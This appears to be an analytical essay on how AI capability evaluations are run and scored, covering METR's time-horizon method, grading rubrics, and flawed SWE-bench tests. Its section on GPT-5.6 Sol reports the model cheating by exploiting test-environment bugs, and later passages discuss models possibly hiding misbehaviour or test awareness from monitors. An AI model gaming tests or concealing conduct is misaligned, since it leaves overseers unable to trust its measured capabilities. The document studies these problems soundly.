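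OpenAI also wanted reports to call a result a lower bound if the model was still improving when the test ended. It noted that raising the budget on AISI's simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million tokens had improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A developer that followed OpenAI's advice could not use a lower bound as proof that its model was below a threshold.

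The company has a commercial interest in some of the advice. It asks outside evaluators to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own programming agent, where its models may perform better. But the developer doesn't want a higher score on a test of dangerous abilities, so the recommendation is easier to trust for those tests.

### Whether enough effort makes every threshold reachable

Critics of maximum effort can point out that pass@k approaches 100% as k grows for any model with some chance of success. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 299 attempts. If one success is enough to cross a threshold, an evaluator who runs enough attempts can get almost any model over it, and the threshold no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

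Extra effort can also erase the differences between models. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source harness raised this to 99.95%, and The Next Web reports that Opus 5 also cleared every level with a harness from Nvidia. If the Strands figure, which is the vendor's own claim, is right, Opus 5 and Astra look equally good when each has its own harness, although Astra scored twice as high on the Standard harness.

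The objection is right about comparisons, which is why they need a shared set-up, but it is less convincing about thresholds because extra computing often stops helping. McFadyen and colleagues found that all six models they tested levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Raising the limit to 10 million tokens added about 0.3 points. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget also added 0.3 points. These results don't suggest that every model can eventually do everything, although the study tested only simple ways of using more computing and a different method might have achieved more.

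A safety test needs only about as much effort as a realistic attacker would put in. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model that succeeds 5% of the time costs $200 per success. Many criminals could afford that, so a 5% success rate would not be very reassuring. If each success cost $10 million, only a government or a very rich group could use the model that way.

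Cost per success can also help evaluators choose how long an attempt should last. It is high at small token budgets because very short attempts rarely succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. Stopping attempts near the budget with the lowest cost per success gives a fair estimate of what the attack would cost an efficient attacker, but it can miss the hardest tasks, which models may solve only at much larger budgets.

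The developer still has to decide which attackers to consider and how much they could spend. OpenAI warned that giving testers too much budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is. Too small a budget hides the problem. Unless the developer names the attacker and the budget beforehand, it can choose either kind of budget after seeing the scores. A budget fixed in tokens will also become outdated as computing gets cheaper. If the price per token halves, an attacker with the same money can make twice as many attempts, so misuse that was too expensive when the model was released may become affordable.

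## Which runs count and which curve is fitted in METR's time horizon

After the runs finish, METR converts a model's hundreds of successes and failures into a time horizon, a single number of hours. In March 2026, METR published several reasonable analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, with estimates from about 5 to 12 hours. Three months later, it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that often cheated. The estimate ranged from 11 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating.

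### From runs to hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon. A 50% horizon of two hours means a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take people two hours, not that it works for two hours. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take people about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five. Where METR has no usable times, it relies on an expert's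 estimate. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent statistical analysis, METR used such estimates for 29% of the tasks.

Each model typically gets eight attempts at each task, according to METR's note of March 2026, though its tracker gives the number as six. Repeated attempts tend to have the same result, so the difference matters less than it would if attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that when a model tried a task several times, it succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected under independence. An eighth attempt at the same task therefore adds much less information than a first attempt at a new task.

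METR then assumes that a model's chance of success, p, falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time people take, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the values that make the observed successes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks instead of 16.

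METR uses a bootstrap to calculate a 95% interval. It draws a random sample of task families from the suite, with repeats allowed, then samples tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and fits the curve again. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting time horizons as the interval. The interval accounts for the chance that the suite happened to contain unusually easy tasks, for example. But it doesn't account for uncertainty about the type of curve, the human times or the treatment of cheating, because these are the same in every repetition.

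The fitted curve also gives an 80% horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five. It equals h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.9 gives 2.6 hours. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have 80% horizons that differ by a factor of two. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, which cannot fit high and middling success rates independently, so they are not separate measurements.

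### How failing easy tasks raises the estimate

When METR examined its own method in March 2026, Opus 4.6 had the highest 50% horizon of any model METR had measured, at 11 hours 59 minutes. As an experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, yet its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

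The logistic curve causes this odd result because it predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.9, a model should fail a one-minute task about once in 370 attempts. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed easy tasks, and in the fit such failures count as very strong evidence against a steep curve. With a slope of 0.6, the expected failure rate is about one in 53, so the same failures are less improbable and the fit shifts toward the shallower curve.

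That shallow slope then applies to long tasks too. Suppose a model succeeds on two-thirds of four-hour tasks. If the slope is 0.9, its success rate falls to 50% at 8.6 hours; if the slope is 0.6, it falls to 50% at 12.7 hours. The suite has too few very long tasks to show where the success rate actually falls to 50%, so a few failures on one-minute tasks can add hours to the estimate.

METR had also been making the curves too shallow by mistake. Until 3 March 2026, its fitting procedure penalised steep slopes. This was a form of regularisation, a common way to stop a statistical model from fitting noise. The penalty tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it exaggerated the progress between them. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

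### Other analyses of Claude Opus 4.6

METR tried 11 other ways of relating success to task length. One used the same slope for every model, and another capped the chance of success at 99.5% so that occasional failures on easy tasks would affect the fit less. Others used curves with thicker tails or made no assumption about the curve's shape. For Opus 4.6, the choice changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

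METR also checked how well each method predicted a model's results on task families left out of the fitting, and the shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian later found the same, with the shared slope more accurate than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With the shared slope, Opus 4.6's time horizon is a little over 8 hours, about 30% below the published figure.

The table compares this with METR's other main variations. Where METR reported a percentage change, the table converts it into an approximate time.

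| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | About 1 h 10 min |
| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | About 9 h | Over 2 h |
| Same slope for every model | About 8 h 20 min | About 1 h 35 min |
| Correction for noisy task times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | About 50 min |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

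The noise correction adjusts for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. METR is more likely to have overestimated the length of the tasks that appear longest, so a model that completes them looks stronger than it is. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the times, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 by 36%, though METR could not rule out a true reduction from zero to 60%. In a cruder check, METR treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent models' horizons by only 10% to 15%.

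The private-tasks analysis leaves out the 34 of 228 tasks that METR or its partners have published, because a model may have seen them in training. This changed most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10% but cut Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference came from four machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded in 97% of attempts on average, compared with 25% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these. METR thinks Opus 4.6 is just unusually good at this kind of task. An analyst could still have excluded all 34 tasks in good faith and reported a 50% horizon of 7 hours for Opus 4.6.

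If a developer had set a 10-hour threshold, Opus 4.6 would have crossed it under the standard method but stayed below it under all five alternatives in the table. METR's exercise was close to a multiverse analysis, and the published 50% horizon was near the top of the range, so it did not give false reassurance about dangerous capabilities. Several of the alternatives raised the 80% horizon, however, so a developer who based its decision on the standard 80% figure could have been reassured too easily.

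METR's variations also left out at least one choice that raises the 50% horizon. METR ignores people's failed attempts at a task, because they often failed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. But a failure after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that counting failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28% to 47%, which would offset much of the reduction from the other variations.

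METR concluded that reasonable choices generally kept the estimate within its 95% interval. That interval was very wide: *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave it as 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. But when METR combined several choices, using only the private tasks, correcting for noise and capping the success rate at 99.5%, the estimate was 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly below the bottom of the interval.

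### Which tasks are in the suite

METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any of these analytical choices, often amounting to a factor of two in either direction. In January 2026, for example, it revised its suite by adding 73 tasks and removing 15, which took the total from 170 to 228, and editing 53 others. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributed most of the changes to the new suite and to chance differences between runs, and a smaller part to its move to different testing software.

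Progress also looked faster, because the estimated horizons of old models had fallen and those of new models had risen. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new suite was better and had good reasons for the changes, such as removing tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring. It also acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks, and it made the changes after seeing the results of many models on the old tasks.

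Long tasks are the weakest part of the suite. The revision increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) pointed out that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit on its ability. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that she did not take the 12-hour figure literally, for much the same reasons.

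Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, went further, arguing that we can learn almost nothing about AI's wider effects from the measure. He objected that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR concedes much of the first point. Unlike a lot of real work, all its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them. METR also accepts that the best engineers would be faster than the people it timed.

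A researcher who helped create the measure replied to such criticisms in a METR note. He agreed that readers overstated the precision of individual estimates, and wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He considered the long-run trend the main result. The tasks span a roughly 10,000-fold range of lengths, so even large errors in individual times change the trend very little. ErnestScribbler's analysis supports him, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, the METR researcher acknowledged that the shortage of long tasks was becoming a problem. He also cited a colleague's warning that if METR had consistently misjudged the length of long tasks, it could also have misjudged the acceleration of progress in 2025.

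This is a good defence of the trend, but it doesn't help much in judging whether a model has crossed a developer's capability threshold. A twofold error in one model's horizon barely affects a line fitted through several years of models, but it can put that model on the wrong side of the threshold.

Equal ratios between horizons may not mean equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian allowed a nonlinear relationship between human time and difficulty, and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. For some older models with horizons in that range, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates fell outside METR's intervals. They warn that difficulty could also level off, or rise unusually steeply, among longer tasks. Where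 it levels off, a small improvement in a model would look like a large jump in its horizon.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release for an independent evaluation, summarised in a post on 26 June (METR, 2026). METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any public model it had tested on the same harness. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task within its constraints.

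METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating, and several people then review the suspect runs. Its standard rule is to mark a cheating run as a failure. For Sol, METR also reported results under two other rules. To see how they work, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a ten-hour task. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly twice and cheats four times.

| Cheating runs | Success rate in the example | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
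|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 25% (2 of 8) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped | 50% (2 of 4) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 75% (6 of 8) | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The fitted curve's slope turns these differences in success rate into larger differences in time horizon. If the ten-hour task were the only evidence and the slope were 0.6, success rates of 25%, 50% and 75% would imply horizons of 1.6, 10 and 62 hours.

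Counting cheating runs as failures assumes that the model would never have solved the task honestly. This is reasonable if the model cheats only when it is stuck, but it underestimates a model that cheats because cheating is quicker. Counting them as successes assumes that the model would have solved the task honestly every time, which is implausible if the model also fails some of its honest attempts.

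Dropping the runs in which the model cheated assumes that it would have done as well in them as it did in its honest runs. If it cheated mainly on attempts that were going badly, the honest runs overstate its ability and 71 hours is too high. Dropping them also left METR without any data on several informative long tasks, so the estimate depended even more on the fitted curve, which had to extend well beyond the longest task in the suite. With a slope of 0.6, raising a model's success rate on 20-hour tasks from 70% to 80% raises its horizon from about 82 hours to about 200. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

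The interval for the standard rule is misleadingly narrow compared with the one for dropping the runs. Treating unknown results as failures gives the bootstrap more data, but the resulting interval leaves out the uncertainty about whether those runs really failed. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" would have no reason to suspect that another rule gave 270 hours.

METR had used its standard rule before it tested Sol, so it did not choose the rule to get a low number. Yet the rule gave the most reassuring of the three figures. The rule had made little difference while cheating was rare, but it determined Sol's result. METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compared the result to bathroom scales that show 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same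 person in boots.

Repairing and rerunning the faulty tasks would have given METR a better answer than any of the three rules. METR could also have changed its instructions, since it thinks its prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. New runs would have shown whether Sol could do the tasks without cheating, but they would have added time to an evaluation that normally takes METR at least one or two weeks.

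### The argument from the trend

METR's own test had not given a usable answer, so it judged Sol using benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

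The trend makes the highest estimate look implausible. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If horizons double every four months, a leading model in late June should have had a horizon of about 26 hours. The highest estimate, 270 hours, is about ten times that and would put Sol more than a year ahead of the trend. The 71-hour estimate is harder to dismiss because it would put Sol about six months ahead.

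But the trend comes from earlier models. It would have predicted about 26 hours for any leading model released that month, including one that had made a dangerous leap. Evaluators test new models partly to find out whether the trend has broken, so they can't rule out a break by assuming that the trend continues. METR later found evidence of a change of pace at Anthropic. Its investigation, published on 5 November 2026 and reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, found that benchmark scores of the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

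OpenAI's scores were evidence about Sol itself, but they came from the company whose model METR was judging. They could also have the same problem as METR's results if Sol cheated on those benchmarks and OpenAI counted the cheating as failure. But OpenAI has a commercial reason to report high programming scores, and a model with a horizon of weeks should have stood out on many tests. The argument would have been much stronger if METR had run a few benchmarks itself, chosen because they were hard to cheat on.

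METR's conclusion also depended on how capable a model must be to be dangerous. In November 2025, METR had judged that a 20-hour horizon would still be too short for a model to greatly speed up AI research. Only the lowest of Sol's three estimates is below 20 hours, and the upper end of its interval is 40 hours. METR's earlier argument would not show that a model with a horizon above 20 hours was safe, though such a model would not necessarily be dangerous.

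Later evidence suggests that METR was right about Sol. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October, after the company had released stronger models, its agents completed 46% of its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A model with a 270-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 should complete about 94% of three-hour tasks. The two rates are not directly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks were different from METR's and probably messier, but they make it unlikely that Sol could have replaced human researchers in June. In a later system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first publicly released model to reach High for self-improvement, the level below Critical. OpenAI made both judgements about its own models, however, and METR had neither in June.

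### METR's independence

METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. The two organisations informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But it acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". OpenAI's right to approve the post matters more because METR's own measurement had failed and the conclusion that Sol was below the threshold relied partly on OpenAI's data.

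METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring. Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI had detected incidents of misconduct and told METR about them. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as attempts to gain power. METR said it might become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to hide it.

Either pattern could be good or bad news, so the amount of misbehaviour that evaluators see doesn't show which it is. Catching obvious misconduct shows that OpenAI's monitoring can detect it, but gives little indication of how much the monitoring misses. To find out, evaluators could plant hidden misbehaviour and count how often the monitors catch it. Transformer also noted that Apollo Research, another safety group that tested Sol, found that it mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. Sol may have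 been less aware of the tests, or aware of them without mentioning it.

### Longer tasks and a different measure

METR has since added longer tasks, and it published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than anything in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Longer tasks should reduce the problem that Opus 4.6 exposed, because they add data at the far end of the curve. But they may worsen the problem of guessed task times, since paying several experts to spend weeks on each task would be very expensive.

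Some of the new tasks require judgement, and models did badly on them. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon based mostly on programming tasks would not have shown these weaknesses.

METR has also proposed the "expenditure horizon", a measure that doesn't sort runs into successes and failures. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. The model is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each of six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

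Measuring an expenditure horizon avoids fitting a logistic curve to passes and failures, but it requires an estimate of what people would spend. METR put that at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work involved, and called the figure very uncertain. If the true cost is higher, the AI models' expenditure horizons are too low. The runs also still need checking. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to have made progress, but METR checked their gains and found that they were random noise.

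## Grading open-ended expert work

Some of METR's newest tasks have no answer key, so its staff had to read and judge the AI models' output. A script can grade a hacking challenge by checking whether the model found a secret phrase, but a research paper or a laboratory plan can be good or bad in many ways. To grade such work, evaluators need a rubric that lists what earns credit, graders to apply it, and a rule for resolving disagreements between graders. Scores will be lower if the rubric requires complete instructions instead of giving credit for useful fragments, or if the graders are strict. Even with the same rubric and graders, the rule for disagreements can determine whether a model crosses a threshold.

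### Two graders and a 20% threshold

Suppose a developer will tighten its safeguards if a model gives useful answers to at least 20% of 100 difficult questions. Two experts grade every answer separately. They agree that 10 answers pass and 75 fail. Of the 15 they disagree on, the first expert passes eight and the second passes the other seven.

| Rule for disagreements | Score | Reaches 20%? |
|---|---|---|
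| Both experts must pass the answer | 10% | No |
| Average of the two experts' scores | 17.5% | No |
| A third expert settles the 15 disputes | 10% to 25% | Only if the third expert passes at least 10 |
| One pass is enough | 25% | Yes |

The experts agree on 85% of the answers, but high agreement is easy to reach because most of the answers are bad. A grader who failed every answer without reading any would agree with the first expert 82% of the time.

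Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The first expert passes 18% of the answers and the second passes 17%. If they graded at random at those rates, they would both pass about 3% of the answers and both fail about 68%, so they would agree 71% of the time. They actually agree 85% of the time, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71), or 0.48. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what a grader who read nothing would get.

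Kappa depends on how common passes are. If each expert had passed half the answers, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70. Safety tests often produce few passes, so percentage agreement is especially likely to overstate the graders' reliability on them. The developer can't determine from either figure how to combine the grades. Requiring both experts to pass an answer makes sense if graders often miss fatal errors, while requiring only one pass makes sense if they often miss a workable idea. A developer who chooses the rule after seeing the grades can pick the one that gives the verdict they prefer.

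### How a rubric treats an early mistake

In OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, whose main result depended on a statistical correction, graders scored accuracy by checking whether an answer included the key steps of a task. If a participant missed a preliminary step, OpenAI gave no points for more advanced steps in the same category, because failing at a basic step would prevent success at the later ones.

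This is a good argument if the question is whether one person could finish the task alone, because ordinary marking could give nine out of ten to a plan that fails at the first step. But the rule can hide a model's help with the later steps, which would matter to someone who could get the missing step from a colleague or another source.

In a simplified example, a task has ten steps worth one point each, and a person without the model gets each step right half the time. The table compares three kinds of help, each of which adds 2.5 points under ordinary marking.

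| Help from the model | Average score, ordinary marking | Average score, credit stops at first mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Last five steps always right | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Every step right 75% of the time | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| First five steps always right | 7.5 | 6.0 |

Under the strict rule, perfect help with the second half of the task barely changes the score, while perfect help with the first half appears to have twice the effect it has under ordinary marking. The rule can therefore hide uplift or exaggerate it. Publishing both scores would show which had happened, and would take little extra work because the graders have already checked the steps.

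OpenAI's graders faced a different problem with completeness, which measured whether an answer included the practical details. People with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that people using only the internet might have found the same details without writing them down. Longer answers may therefore account for part of the gain in completeness.

One outside expert graded the answers, a second confirmed the grades, and an AI model checked them again. Confirming a grade is easier than giving one independently, because the first grade influences the second grader. OpenAI didn't report how often the two experts disagreed, so readers can't calculate a kappa or see how a different rule for resolving disagreements would have changed the scores.

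### Code that passes its tests

Evaluators can grade software automatically by running tests, but code that passes every test can still have faults that would lead a person to reject it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic grading with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted them without seeing the tests, and its code passed in 38% of runs.

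METR's staff then reviewed one run from each of 15 tasks by hand. They looked for core functions that did not work, too few tests, poor documentation, poor formatting, and other quality problems. Any one of these was enough to fail a run, and all 15 failed.

Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. Only one of the four had a fault in its core functions, so three would have succeeded if working code had been the only criterion. But all four included too few tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that someone would need an average of 26 minutes to repair each one, compared with an average of 1.3 hours to complete each task in the full set.

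Four successes are too few to show that no such code would be acceptable. A reviewer who accepted half of all code that passed the tests would still reject four in a row about 6% of the time. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the code and did not work on the projects.

METR (2026) addressed these weaknesses in a larger study based on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes) written by five AI models. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems, and METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one.

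The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Standards may have risen since, but the result also suggests that maintainers often disagree about what is good enough.

METR used the 68% to adjust the AI models' scores. If the maintainers approved 34% of a model's patches, METR counted that as 50%, because 34 is half of 68. The models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their automatic scores with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. METR's summary was that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

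The size of the adjustment is uncertain because it is based on 47 patches. The 95% interval for the human approval rate runs from about 54% to 80%, so a model with 34% approval could have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. However, the models' adjusted scores would be well below their automatic scores anywhere in that range.

The choice of grader had an even larger effect on time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes when automatic tests graded its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR warned that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because most SWE-bench problems take people a similar amount of time, but it still considered the difference in level robust.

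Stricter grading lowered the models' apparent ability. That is appropriate for estimating how much work they would save a maintainer, but it could mislead in a safety test. A hacker does not need well-documented code that follows a project's style, so a developer that applied maintainers' standards to attack code could report a low score for a model whose attacks work. But some of METR's maintainers rejected patches for failing to fix the problem or for breaking something else, and those faults would matter to a hacker too. METR also pointed out that the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review.

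### Tests that reject correct code

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

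- In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One test looked for a function with a specific name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description did not request. One description covered a single bug, while its tests covered three.
- Another 5.1% had other flaws.

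OpenAI chose these problems because a model had often failed them, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the 500, although the problems OpenAI did not audit may include more.

Even 16% is a lot for a benchmark on which the best models differ by a few points. The highest score at the time was 80.9%. The model with that score solved about 97% of the other 418 problems if it failed all 82 flawed ones, but only about 77% if it passed them all, which it might have done if it had seen the solutions in training.

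OpenAI found evidence that such training raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them, the model referred to release notes that described the required change. Because flawed tests lower scores and leaked solutions raise them, the published score could be too low or too high. This error matters for safety because OpenAI tracks programming ability under the framework that contains its capability thresholds.

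METR had also checked whether the tests rejected good code. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 problems and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only one problem (3.7%). This result gives little reason to doubt OpenAI's audit, though the two seem to conflict. METR asked whether particular patches deserved approval, while OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and a patch can fail a flawed test and also be wrong. METR's sample was also small, not random, and not focused on the hardest problems.

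The two studies found errors in opposite directions partly because they reviewed different kinds of results. METR mostly reviewed successes, where a grading error can only have raised the score. OpenAI reviewed problems that a model often failed, where a grading error had probably lowered it. An evaluator who wants an accurate score has to check samples of both successes and failures.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026, but in July it reported similar flaws in that benchmark. It explained that programmers write tests, often after a long discussion, to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. It also noted that more capable models make such flaws easier to find.

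### Research papers graded by rival authors

Nobody can write an automatic test for whether a research paper is original. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling a language model's personality traits. The other was about building a detector that warns when a model that predicts from tables of data has become less accurate. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing for experiments.

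An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper on the conference's criteria.

| Criterion | Personality paper | Detector paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers objected to their judgement. The agents relied on small or artificial datasets, and the detector agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work. Both agents failed under the conference's rubric but would have passed under one for engineering. A developer worried about automated AI research would have to decide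 which rubric better measures the danger.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and are among the study's co-authors. They might therefore have preferred the human approach, which would lower the agent's score and make AI look less capable than it is. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed this risk, and also that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit.

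One reason not to rely on ordinary anonymous review is that it is very noisy. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. These figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers and that kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only about 0.33. A company could also submit many AI-written papers, announce the one that a conference accepted and never mention the others.

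The two rejections are probably right. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 are low enough to justify rejection even if the experts were somewhat biased, and AI reviewers identified many of the same faults. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed to make an original contribution in a further run on the detector question, so the result doesn't seem specific to one model or harness. But the study had only one expert per paper and nothing equivalent to METR's human patches. If the same experts had graded a few human-written papers without knowing who wrote them, readers could have seen how strict they were.

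Some of the rubric also has little to do with research ability. Both papers would have failed the conference's pre-review checks because they ran past the nine-page limit onto a tenth page. This shows that the agents did not follow instructions, but a company that wanted an AI model to speed up its own research would hardly care about the extra length.

### AI models as graders

Evaluators increasingly use AI models as graders because experts are slow and expensive. Three legal experts were paid about $221 to grade 50 cases for *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks. The paper reports that its AI grader agreed with the experts on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. The two experts in the earlier example agreed on 85% of answers but had a lower kappa, because more of their agreement would be expected by chance.

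Agreement can be much higher when the rubric is specific. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how well AI agents respond after hackers break into a network. A security expert regraded the agents' work at 60 checkpoints and came within one point of the AI graders' scores on 98% of them. The kappa was 0.94, though this version of kappa gives credit for near misses and so tends to be higher than one that counts only exact matches. Because only one expert regraded the work, the study can't show how much experts would disagree with each other.

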